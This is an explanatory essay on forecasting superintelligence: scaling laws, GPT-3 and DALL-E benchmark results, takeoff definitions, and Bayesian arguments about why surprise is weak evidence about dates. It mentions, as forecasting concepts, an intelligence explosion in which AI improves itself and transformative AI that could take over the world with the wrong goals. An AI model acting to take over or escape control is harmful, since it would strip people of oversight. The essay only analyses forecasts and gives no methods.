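# How fast AI could go from today's systems to superintelligence, and how much surprising capabilities say about when

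## The question, its terms, and why GPT-3 and DALL-E raised it

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. As of December 2026, nobody has built such a system. Researchers disagree about when someone will, and about how quickly AI would get there after matching human abilities. The argument is decades old, but it reached a wide public after 2020, when GPT-3, which writes text, and then DALL-E, which draws pictures, did things that few people had expected computers to do so soon. Many who saw the results concluded that superintelligence must be near.

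That conclusion is a claim about timing, based on the fact that observers were surprised. To support it, a forecaster has to settle what exactly is expected to arrive, how far today's systems are from it, how fast progress is closing that gap, and whether the pace will change once AI does AI research.

Much of the literature forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI at human level, a lower threshold than superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that can match or outdo people at most economically valuable work, in many fields. Getting a date for superintelligence from a date for AGI requires an estimate of the time between the two.

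### How such systems work

GPT-3 and DALL-E are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a passage of text, into a prediction. The adjustable numbers inside the function are called parameters, and they are set by training. A program gives the network an example, measures how wrong its prediction was (the "loss"), shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that came mostly from the internet. Computing power, or "compute," is the capacity to do the arithmetic this requires. A developer gets more of it by buying more or better chips, or by running them for longer.

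A scaling law is an observed regularity that links the loss to the amount of compute, data or parameters. In its usual form the loss falls as a power of the input:

L ≈ a · C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of past training runs. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining loss by about 11 percent. Progress of this kind is predictable but expensive, because each further cut of the same percentage takes ten times as much compute as the last.

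A scaling law predicts a larger model's loss, but not which abilities the model will have at that loss. So a researcher could forecast GPT-3's loss quite well and still find its abilities astonishing.

### GPT-3 and DALL-E

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Before then, developers usually had to train a language model further on thousands of labeled examples for it to do a new task well. The researchers instead put between ten and a hundred worked examples into the text they gave GPT-3, and the model continued the pattern with no change to its parameters. After examples of sums, it got every two-digit addition right and 80 percent of three-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit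 sums right. People in the United States who were asked to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones were right 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. But GPT-3 got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right, and it could not spell a word backwards.

Many readers were struck by how little OpenAI had changed to make GPT-3. The method was close to the one behind GPT-2, with a bigger network and more data. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop on the model found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up. If size alone produces new abilities, then anyone with enough money can get more of them, and governments and large companies had far more money than OpenAI had spent. The writer Gwern Branwen had expected the returns to size to be fading by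 about 100 billion parameters, but they were not. Gwern's essay on GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, takes this as support for the view that general intelligence is "just" simple networks and learning methods at a scale nobody had yet reached. Others disagreed. The subheading of a 2020 press report, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, said that the model "won't bring us closer to true intelligence."

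DALL-E, a 12-billion-parameter relative of GPT-3 that produced images from written captions, followed in January 2021. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, first trained a network to compress each picture into a grid of 1,024 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192. They then trained a second network on 250 million pairs of text and image from the internet to predict caption and picture as a single stream, so that it produced an image the same way a language model continues a sentence. Human judges rated its images more realistic than an earlier system's 90 percent of the time. DALL-E could also redraw a given picture in another style, such as a sketch. Its developers wrote in the announcement, OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), that they "did not anticipate that this capability would emerge." They also reported that the model mixed up which color belonged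 to which object as captions grew longer.

DALL-E upset a different expectation than GPT-3 had. People had expected creative work to be the last kind of human work that machines could do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described a future in 2014 in which machines would do technical work and only humans would do creative work (Fortune, 2023). When OpenAI released the much better DALL-E 2 in 2022, Altman wrote that forecasters a decade earlier had expected AI to affect physical work first, then cognitive work, then "maybe someday" creative work. Altman added that the order now looked reversed, The Decoder reported. That August, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose spent several days with the program and urged readers, in *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* (2022), to start taking AI's potential and risks seriously.

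DALL-E could draw before machines could do most physical work, which mainly showed that the old ranking of difficulty was wrong. People had expected physical work to be automated first and creative work last, so progress in creative work made the rest seem close. But a program that could draw had not brought the automation of physical work any closer.

### From surprise to nearness

Stripped down, the reasoning goes:

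1. This system does something I thought was far off.
2. So AI progress is faster than I thought.
3. So superintelligence is closer than I thought.

People rarely state it this plainly, though one well-known post comes close. In April 2022 a contributor to the forum LessWrong published *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement much concerned with risks from AI.) Based on one week's papers, the contributor put the chance at more than 30 percent that only three to seven years remained before AI reached "extremely dangerous levels of capability." One of the papers was on PaLM, a new Google language model, and the list reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) also included DALL-E 2. The word "retracted" was added to the title within days, after critical comments.

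Each step requires something that the previous one does not supply. Step 1 describes a mismatch between a system and somebody's expectations. Step 2 attributes the mismatch to the speed of progress, though the task might have been easier than it looked. Step 3 requires an estimate of the remaining distance, because speed alone does not give an arrival time. It also requires some view of what happens between human level and superintelligence, which neither GPT-3 nor DALL-E allowed anyone to observe directly.

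Gwern's argument is better than one based only on amazement because it compares two predictions, one that the returns to scale would fade and one that they would continue. GPT-3's results supported the second.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

Step 3 mixes up two quantities, timelines and takeoff speed, neither of which determines the other. A timeline is a forecast of the date when AI will reach a stated capability, and is best given as a probability distribution. Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to go from one stated level to a much higher one, such as from human level to superintelligence.

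Tom Davidson forecast a late but fast takeoff in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. His model's median date for AGI was 2043, then 20 years away. But his best guess was that superintelligence would follow in less than a year, because a huge number of AIs doing research would speed up work on AI software more than tenfold.

Now suppose instead that AI matches human professionals in 2028 but then needs twenty years of ordinary research to become superintelligent. In this early but slow case, superintelligence arrives in 2048, later than on Davidson's median path. The retraction of the post leans toward a similar view, though without the numbers. It keeps the estimate for roughly human-level AI but withdraws the alarm, partly because it was not clear that AI built in this way could improve itself quickly. Someone can be right to expect human-level AI soon and still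 learn little from that about when superintelligence will arrive.

Definitions of takeoff also differ in where they start. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) measures it from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends at 100 percent. "Readily" means that organizations would find the switch profitable and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. Davidson concedes that 20 percent is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars could meet a 5 percent threshold, and by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy.

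Davidson's median estimate for going from 20 to 100 percent was three years, with a 10 percent chance that it would take less than about four months and a 10 percent chance that it would take more than twenty years. The same forecast therefore gives a takeoff of about three years by Davidson's definition and under a year by Bostrom's. A reader who saw the two figures separately might well think that two experts disagreed.

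The words "slow" and "fast" are also confusing. Scott Alexander, discussing the report on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but very steep. Writers had used "slow takeoff" for a gradual path, on which each generation of AI speeds up research on the next, and "fast takeoff" for a sudden jump, perhaps after one key insight. But AI starts speeding up research earlier on the gradual path, so the "slow" world is ahead of the "fast" one before the jump. Giving the length of time between stated levels of AI capability avoids this confusion.

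People's views about takeoff can still change what they infer from a new result. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu answered the April 2022 post with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022). They offered even odds that no more than one of seven milestones, including high scores on mathematics and programming tests, would occur before 2026. Critics objected that such a modest list implied that the two men had short timelines too. Barnett replied that this depends on how one expects takeoff to happen. People who expect a sudden takeoff think a minimal program that can rewrite its own code would be enough to lead to superintelligence, so they take good test scores as a sign that it is close. Barnett expected a gradual takeoff and saw a huge gap between good scores and AI that can automate a wide range of labor. Both men conceded the bet in 2023, more than two years early,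 having badly underestimated how fast AI would pass the tests. The bet could not settle how far those tests were from superintelligence.

### The intelligence explosion

The argument that AI could go quickly from human level to superintelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 essay, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine," Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion." He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't affect his argument about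 what would happen afterwards, because when such a machine is built and how fast AI improves after that are separate questions.

Later writers relaxed the assumption that a single machine must rewrite itself. The introductory site AISafety.info points out that companies can use AI to make money and spend it on better AI, and that developers can copy AI workers and run them faster than people. It adds that in chess and Go, only years passed between programs that matched the best players and programs far beyond them. Improvement is easier in games because a program can readily practice against itself and the winner is always clear. AI research requires experiments on scarce chips, and the results of economists' models of self-improvement, including Davidson's, depend largely on how much this slows progress.

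### AI in December 2026

GPT-3 is more than six years old and a poor guide to what AI can do. The strongest public systems, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the system plans, writes and runs code, and corrects its own mistakes over many steps. These systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Mathematicians have used AI to settle problems that had been open for decades. At the leading companies, AI writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research, the activity Good's argument depends on.

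## Why being surprised is not the same as having evidence about dates

*Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, compares what AI had achieved with what the site's users had predicted. It argues that if the achievements generally surprised them, moving toward shorter timelines seems reasonable. In some cases that is correct. But to learn about dates from an achievement, a forecaster has to compare how probable it would be if superintelligence were near with how probable it would be if superintelligence were far away, and being surprised does not establish either probability.

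### Surprise and the likelihood ratio

The surprise of an observation E is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave it beforehand:

surprise(E) = −log₂ P(E)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit of surprise is the bit. An event with a probability of one half has one bit of surprise, and a one-in-a-thousand event has about ten.

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses. Let "near" be the hypothesis that superintelligence arrives within ten years, and "far" the hypothesis that it does not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if near is true, divided by its probability if far is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, is simplest in terms of odds:

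P(near | E) / P(far | E) = [P(near) / P(far)] × [P(E | near) / P(E | far)]

In words, the new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. P(E), the only quantity that surprise depends on, cancels out.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that superintelligence is near, and might then see any of three things.

| Observation | Probability if near | Probability if far | Surprise | Likelihood ratio | Belief in near afterwards |
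|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.2 bits | 1.5 | 27% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.25 bits | 3 | 43% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 6.6 bits | 1 | 20% |

For A, the forecaster's overall probability was 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.22, which gives 2.2 bits. The likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375, or 27 percent. For B, the same steps give an overall probability of 0.42 and odds of 0.75, or 43 percent. So B is much less surprising than A but moves the forecaster about three times as far. C is the most surprising of the three but should not move the forecaster at all. A real example of C might be a language model that turns out to be brilliant at some obscure puzzle, if nobody had a reason to expect this more in one world than in the other.

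*Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* recounts Itti and Baldi's extreme example of a television showing random static. If each dot is equally likely to be black or white, any particular pattern on a 100 by 100 grid is so improbable that it carries 10,000 bits of surprise, yet a viewer learns nothing from seeing that pattern rather than another. Itti and Baldi proposed measuring surprise instead by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. *Novelty or Surprise?* explains that, by this measure, an observation that is improbable under both of two models is hardly surprising. The feeling of astonishment does not distinguish improbable observations from those that should change beliefs, so a demonstration can shock people and still give them little reason to change a forecast date.

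### What else makes people surprised

The simplest reason for being surprised by a capability is not having followed the field. Someone who had never heard of GPT-2 might have given GPT-3's arithmetic a probability of 1 percent, while a researcher who knew the earlier results might have given it 40 percent. The first person gets 6.6 bits of surprise and the second 1.3, but superintelligence is equally near for both. *Updating my AI timelines* describes shortening a forecast after using ChatGPT and similar models, and attributes the change to "my own prior state of ignorance" rather than to major new capabilities in GPT-3.5. Someone in that position may well be right to change their forecast, but they should base the change on everything they had missed, including any evidence for later dates, and not just on the latest demonstration.

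Even experts get surprised when they are overconfident. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 20 developments, when the true chance of each is 20 percent. About four will happen, and each will come as a shock. The forecaster should raise these estimates, but the surprises don't necessarily mean that the field has sped up.

A demonstration can also impress people without showing how reliable a system is. A system that produces something impressive in 3 percent of attempts has a 95 percent chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts. If the developer shows only the best result, the audience will almost certainly see something impressive whether the system succeeds 3 percent of the time or half the time. That result favors the more reliable system by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. Someone who saw all 100 attempts could tell the two systems apart immediately.

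The last cause is that people judge how hard a task is by how hard it is for them. Nobody knows in advance how much thought a task really requires, or how easily a machine can get around it with a shortcut. The first impressive tasks that AI manages will therefore tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had overestimated most. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) calls this "adverse selection against AI accomplishments." Some people once thought that a computer would need to make progress toward general intelligence to become world chess champion. Yudkowsky writes that when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the main lesson was that a machine can play superb chess without methods that carry over to anything else. He drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the game Go, because its designers had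 applied fairly general learning methods to one game. Both victories were famous surprises, so an observer had to look at how the programs worked to see that they were different evidence.

### Expecting to be impressed

In an earlier essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky begins with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. If the woman had led a bad life, this proved her guilt. If she had led a good life, this proved it too, since witches try to appear virtuous. Probability theory rules out that way of reasoning, because a belief today has to equal the average of the beliefs one might hold after looking, with each weighted by its probability:

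P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E)

H is the hypothesis and E the evidence. In the example above, the forecaster gave observation B a probability of 42 percent, and seeing it would raise their belief in near from 20 percent to 43 percent. The equation then requires that belief to drop from 20 percent to 3.4 percent if B fails to appear. Observation A is weaker evidence, so its absence would lower the belief only to 18 percent. Anyone who would treat an achievement as alarming therefore has to treat its absence as reassuring, by an amount that depends on these probabilities. People easily forget this downward revision, because a year without surprises doesn't prompt them to make it.

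In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to the release of new AI models. He had noticed that people, himself included, became more worried with each release, although they had known that better models were coming. He writes about the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals, but the arithmetic is the same for dates. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80 percent sure that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart." This person will put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and at 10 percent if it isn't, so today they should put it at 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 percent.

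This person can predict, with 80 percent confidence, that they will become more worried. Carlsmith stresses that this is not irrational. A likely small rise, from 42 to 50 percent, balances an unlikely large fall, from 42 to 10. It would be a mistake to say 10 percent today, while GPT-6 is still abstract, and then jump to 50 when it arrives more or less as expected. Similarly, someone who expects next year's AI to write excellent software, and expects to shorten their timeline when they see it, should make most of that change now.

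By the same rule, the chance that a belief will ever rise to x times its present value is at most 1 in x. Someone at 5 percent should see at most a 50 percent chance of ever reaching 10 percent, and at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 50 percent. Carlsmith used himself as a cautionary example. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65 percent. Those figures imply that he would put the danger at only about 8 percent once such systems existed. When he pictured facing machines that outdid people in science and strategy, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith blames a gap between explicit belief and gut feeling. He had expected language models to improve fast, but part of him was still surprised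 when he tried the new ones.

Carlsmith doesn't think people should defend an old estimate for the sake of consistency. If it was simply bad, it is better to say "oops" and move as far as the evidence requires. Some sound views also imply that worry should rise for a while. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a person in a boat is 80 percent sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and thinks one waterfall in ten is deadly. If there is no waterfall, a sign at the one-mile mark will say so. The chance of death is 8 percent now and will probably rise to 10 percent at that mark, even though the person will probably survive. Seeing no sign justifies a rise only from 8 to 10 percent, so a person who jumps to 50 percent did not believe the first number.

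The rule applies to a timeline forecast only if the claim is fixed, such as "superintelligence by the end of 2036," because "within ten years" is a different claim every year. A comment below Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the final roll. If superintelligence depends on a discovery of that kind, a sensible forecaster's estimate of the remaining time will stay the same until the discovery is made.

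The rule also does not hold for medians, which forecasters usually report. Suppose a forecaster puts 40 percent on 2030 and 60 percent on 2060, and next year's results will show which is right. The median is 2060. It has a 40 percent chance of moving thirty years earlier and no chance of moving later, so the forecaster should expect it to move earlier on average. The expected change in the mean date, 2048, is zero. A median that moves earlier therefore does not prove that the forecaster made a mistake. Even if medians repeatedly move in one direction, readers need to check what the forecasters had said about the rest of the distribution.

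### Why no demonstration may settle the matter

Even if most surprises are weak evidence, Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay argues against waiting for a better one. Its title refers to a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students reacted 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back because they fear looking foolish. An alarm removes that fear because everyone hears it and knows that the others do too, even though visible smoke is a better sign that something is actually burning. He argues that there may be plenty of signs that AGI is coming, but that nothing short of AGI itself will work as an alarm.

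Several of Yudkowsky's reasons concern how little people inside a field can tell about when a breakthrough will come. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the answer is two years off or decades off. The date also depends on the people who know most, and almost everyone else is further from a solution than they are. Researchers also judge the distance by how hard the work is with present tools, and the tools improve. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one computer science student could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed with neural networks five years earlier.

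He also doubted that most confident statements about AGI rested on any model of progress. At a conference where well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. They named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. AI then scored 50 to 60 percent on that test. Within months researchers had reached about 70 percent, so the prediction still held, but by a much smaller margin.

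The most important reason is that we have no statistics on how likely a surprising capability is if AGI is near compared with if it is far. Yudkowsky remarks that if we had watched a thousand Earths develop AI, we might know that a computer champion at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI. We have only one Earth, so both probabilities are somebody's judgment. Anyone who dislikes the conclusion can say that the task turned out to be easier than it looked, which has often been true.

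In the essay, Yudkowsky listed signs that skeptical researchers said would convince them. One was an AI that seemed pretty smart in conversation, which he treated as equivalent to already having AGI. After ChatGPT came out in 2022, a commenter asked whether it counted as AGI or whether their own perception was wrong. So a machine can seem smart in conversation years before superintelligence, contrary to what Yudkowsky assumed. But his broader prediction was right, since people saw this sign and still disagreed about what it meant.

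These arguments undermine confidence in short timelines as well as long ones, so they aren't a case for short timelines, though they are sometimes read that way. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out that not knowing when AI will come is different from knowing that it is a long way off. Not knowing is equally different from knowing that it is close. Yudkowsky himself says that people called flight fifty years away when it really was fifty years away.

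Katja Grace (2021) rejects the idea that people sit in the smoke until an alarm rings. Even real fire alarms often fail to get a group to act. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm ringing, in which a person alone got up to investigate while a person among actors stayed put. She thinks groups mostly come to act on dangers through accumulating evidence, escalating discussion, and a few people who risk embarrassment by speaking early.

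Bayes' rule supports Grace here, because no single observation has to be decisive. Three observations as strong as B would raise the probability of the near hypothesis from 20 percent to 87 percent if they were independent given each hypothesis. That condition is hard to meet because successive results often share a method. DALL-E used much the same method as GPT-3, so anyone who had learned from GPT-3 that the method scales had less to learn from DALL-E. Later successes from the same method can feel like new evidence even though most of the information came with the first.

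### When the forecaster's model has failed

One can accept all of this arithmetic and still defend learning from surprise, on the grounds that a forecast comes from a model of how AI progresses. If something happens that was very unlikely under that model, the forecaster should trust the model less, and therefore also the distant date it produced.

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. In its opening example, someone expects a warm morning because of the weather forecast, then opens the curtains and sees fresh snow. They might be surprised because their expectation was wrong, or because they now have to change how much they trust the forecast. One of the definitions, Bayes factor surprise, is useful for the second possibility. According to *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), this measure compares how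 probable the observation was for a naive observer with how probable it was for an informed one. If the observation was more probable for the naive observer, the informed observer's knowledge was misleading.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a detailed model of AI progress is 90 percent likely to be right. The forecaster puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 5 percent if the model is right and 30 percent if it is wrong, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 percent. Then a system appears that had a 2 percent chance of appearing if the model is right and 20 percent if it is wrong. The chance that the model is wrong rises from 10 to 53 percent, and the chance of superintelligence within ten years more than doubles, to 0.47 × 5 + 0.53 × 30, or about 18 percent. This happens even if the new system has no direct bearing on superintelligence under either view. The likelihood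 ratio between arrival within ten years and later arrival is about 2.7, almost as strong as observation B, and it comes entirely from the higher chance that the model is wrong.

The forecaster needs to have set aside that 10 percent in advance. *Mutual Information Surprise* notes that as data accumulate, an observer who only adjusts the settings of a single model becomes "stubborn" and can overlook rare but important anomalies. A forecaster with one model and no doubts about it would have dismissed the new system as a fluke.

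Often there is a reason to be less sure of a forecast but no rival model to replace it. In that case the distribution should get wider, which can matter a great deal even if the median stays the same. Suppose the median wait for superintelligence is 40 years, with an 80 percent range of 25 to 64 years. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, the chance of superintelligence within ten years is less than 1 in 10,000. If the 80 percent range widens to between 8 and 200 years and the median stays at 40, that chance rises to 13 percent, a change that would be missed by anyone who quoted only the median.

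In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues for spreading probability over a wide range of dates, mainly because well-informed experts disagree so much. He is forecasting transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years. Although his median is over a decade away, he thinks governments should prepare for transformative AI to arrive soon.

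In the 40-year example, widening the forecast also raises the chance of a wait longer than a century, from under 1 percent to 23 percent. For a forecaster who already expected superintelligence soon, with a median of 5 years, the same loss of confidence lowers the chance of it arriving within ten years from 97 to 71 percent. Being wrong about AI is a reason to be less sure, but being less sure makes an early arrival more likely only for people who had been confident that it was far off.

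So the defense works when the failed model was the reason for the low near-term probability. Someone who expected a long wait because they thought bigger networks would soon stop improving loses the reason for that forecast if the networks keep improving. Someone else may expect a long wait because computing power is expensive, and may also have believed that machines could not draw. DALL-E shows that this person was wrong about drawing, but their timeline didn't depend on that belief. The defense is stronger when the errors keep going in the same direction, since that suggests moving the whole distribution earlier as well as widening it.

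### When a surprise is strong evidence

Strong evidence that superintelligence is near will surprise people who firmly believe it is far. A likelihood ratio of 10, which would take the forecaster from 20 percent to 71 percent, requires an event with a probability of at most 0.1 if superintelligence is far, because no probability exceeds 1. But a surprising event is not necessarily strong evidence, as the television static shows. We also need to know whether the event was likely if superintelligence is near.

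How much a surprising event should change a forecast depends partly on why people thought it was improbable. Suppose those who expected a long wait had said that an ability would require new ideas, and a system then gained it by a known method. That would count against the reasons for their forecast, provided the method was general enough to help with whatever else superintelligence requires. Deep Blue's method was too narrow for that, while AlphaGo's was more general. Observers also need to know how often the system fails and whether the result adds anything to what earlier systems had shown.

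All this is much easier to judge if forecasters wrote down their probabilities beforehand. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023) concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts, and urged them to register forecasts for the next two years. After an event, people find it hard to recall how likely they had thought it was. They find it even harder to judge, without being swayed by the result, how likely it would have been if superintelligence were fifty years away.

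## What GPT-3 and DALL-E showed, and how people changed their forecasts

Few people wrote down what they expected of GPT-3 before OpenAI described it in May 2020, but several explained afterwards how and why they had changed their forecasts. Many people formed their opinion of GPT-3 from a few striking samples, so it helps to look at the test results before judging those explanations.

### What GPT-3 could and could not do

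Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. The table shows the percentage of questions that four of them answered correctly when the prompt included worked examples.

| Task | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 32.1 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 4.5 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100 |
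| Removing stray symbols from a word | 4.2 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 32.5 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 36.8 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Trivia scores rose with every increase in model size. Accuracy on addition jumped from 12 to 56 percent when the model doubled in size from 6.7 billion parameters. On the sentence test, where guessing gets about a third of the answers right, making the model more than a hundred times larger raised the score by only four points.

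The loss was much more regular. As compute grew by another factor of a hundred, the loss followed the power law that researchers had found in smaller models, with only small deviations. But the law did not predict that addition would improve sharply between 7 and 13 billion parameters, or that the model would still be unable to reverse a word at 175 billion. Researchers have since argued over how sudden such jumps really are.

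GPT-2 had shown a weak ability to do tasks it had not been trained for, scoring 4 percent on one set of questions. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI thought it plausible that learning from the prompt would improve strongly with model size, and they designed GPT-3's tests to find out. They had guessed correctly that it would improve, but had not predicted which tasks would work.

The researchers also checked whether GPT-3 was repeating answers from its training text. Of 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, they found only 17 in that text, and the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating. The stray-symbol task is even better evidence of learning from the prompt, because hardly anyone writes such puzzles on the internet. GPT-3 got 8 percent right with instructions alone, 45 percent after one example, and 67 percent after a hundred. For tasks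 in general, though, the researchers could not tell whether the model learned something new from the examples or recognized a task it had learned in training.

GPT-3 failed in odd ways. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and in long passages it repeated itself and sometimes contradicted itself. Brown and colleagues expected that enlarging a pure text predictor would eventually stop improving it, partly because such a model has no experience of the physical world and partly because useful assistants need to take actions toward a goal. They suggested adding images, learning from human judgments, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior.

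In 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued that ever more hardware and data was not the way forward, because doubling the size of the best model had gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to guess the last word of a passage. GPT-3, ten times larger than the record holder, then raised the best score from 68 to 76 percent without examples and to 86 percent with them. The last ten points overstate what size contributed, because they came partly from the examples showing the model that the answer had to be a single word. Even so, forecasters who expected a long wait because they thought scaling was running out had good reason to reconsider.

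### What DALL-E and DALL-E 2 could and could not do

When Ramesh and colleagues asked DALL-E for a tapir made of accordion, it drew tapirs with accordions for bodies. They saw this as a rudimentary ability to combine unusual concepts. DALL-E was less reliable when asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog. Sometimes it put sweaters on both animals, and sometimes it drew the hedgehog walking a smaller hedgehog. On a specialized collection of bird pictures, DALL-E did far worse than the best earlier system.

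Viewers also saw only selected images. DALL-E normally produced 512 images for each caption, and another network, CLIP, picked the best by scoring how well each one fit the caption. The images that human judges preferred had also been filtered this way, so they did not show how often DALL-E got a picture right.

OpenAI described DALL-E 2 in April 2022, in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022). One network turned a caption into CLIP's numerical summary of a suitable picture. A second network generated a picture from that summary using diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. DALL-E 2 scored 10.4 on a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better, compared with about 28 for DALL-E.

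GLIDE, which OpenAI published in December 2021, had already achieved most of that improvement, with a score of 12.2. In direct comparisons, human judges slightly preferred GLIDE's images for realism and for fitting the caption, but strongly preferred DALL-E 2's for variety. Yet it was DALL-E 2 that astonished the public and appeared on lists of reasons for alarm that spring. People who already knew about GLIDE had much less to learn from DALL-E 2.

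DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at drawing a red cube on top of a blue cube. Its developers suspected that CLIP's summary does not record which property belongs to which object. DALL-E 2 also garbled the lettering on a sign meant to read "deep learning." *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) reports that the system sometimes gave one property to several unrelated objects at once, and mentions an earlier test in which it failed to understand spatial relations. DALL-E 2's pictures were far better than those DALL-E made in 2021, but it confused cubes as DALL-E had confused sweaters. Better-looking images were therefore weak evidence that the system had improved at following complicated descriptions.

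### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* offers an explanation of how predicting text could produce arithmetic. A network can memorize tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so memorizing comes first. But it cannot memorize every sum on the internet, and with enough examples, the simplest way to predict them all is to add. Gwern suggests that the same pressure also applies to tasks. The text contains so many slightly different tasks that learning each one separately would take too much of the network's capacity, and it does better by learning how to pick up a task from its context.

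On this account, a developer can produce new abilities by making the network and its data large and varied enough, without designing each one. Gwern also argued that there was a lot of room left to scale. GPT-3 used a design from early 2018, learned from text alone, and cost roughly $5 million to train, so a version with trillions of parameters looked affordable. Gwern had expected the gains from larger networks to shrink, so GPT-3 was strong evidence that progress is faster than people thought, which is the second step in the argument that surprising capabilities mean superintelligence is near.

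The essay has less to offer on the third step, from faster progress to a nearer arrival. Gwern asks how anyone could predict which abilities will emerge when, and has no answer. He gives no date for human-level AI, only the expectation that the 2020s "should be quite interesting." He also says people should ask whether there is any way GPT-3's approach might work, rather than whether there is any way it might not. That is a good reply to people who rule the approach out, but a forecaster also has to estimate how likely it is to work, and by when.

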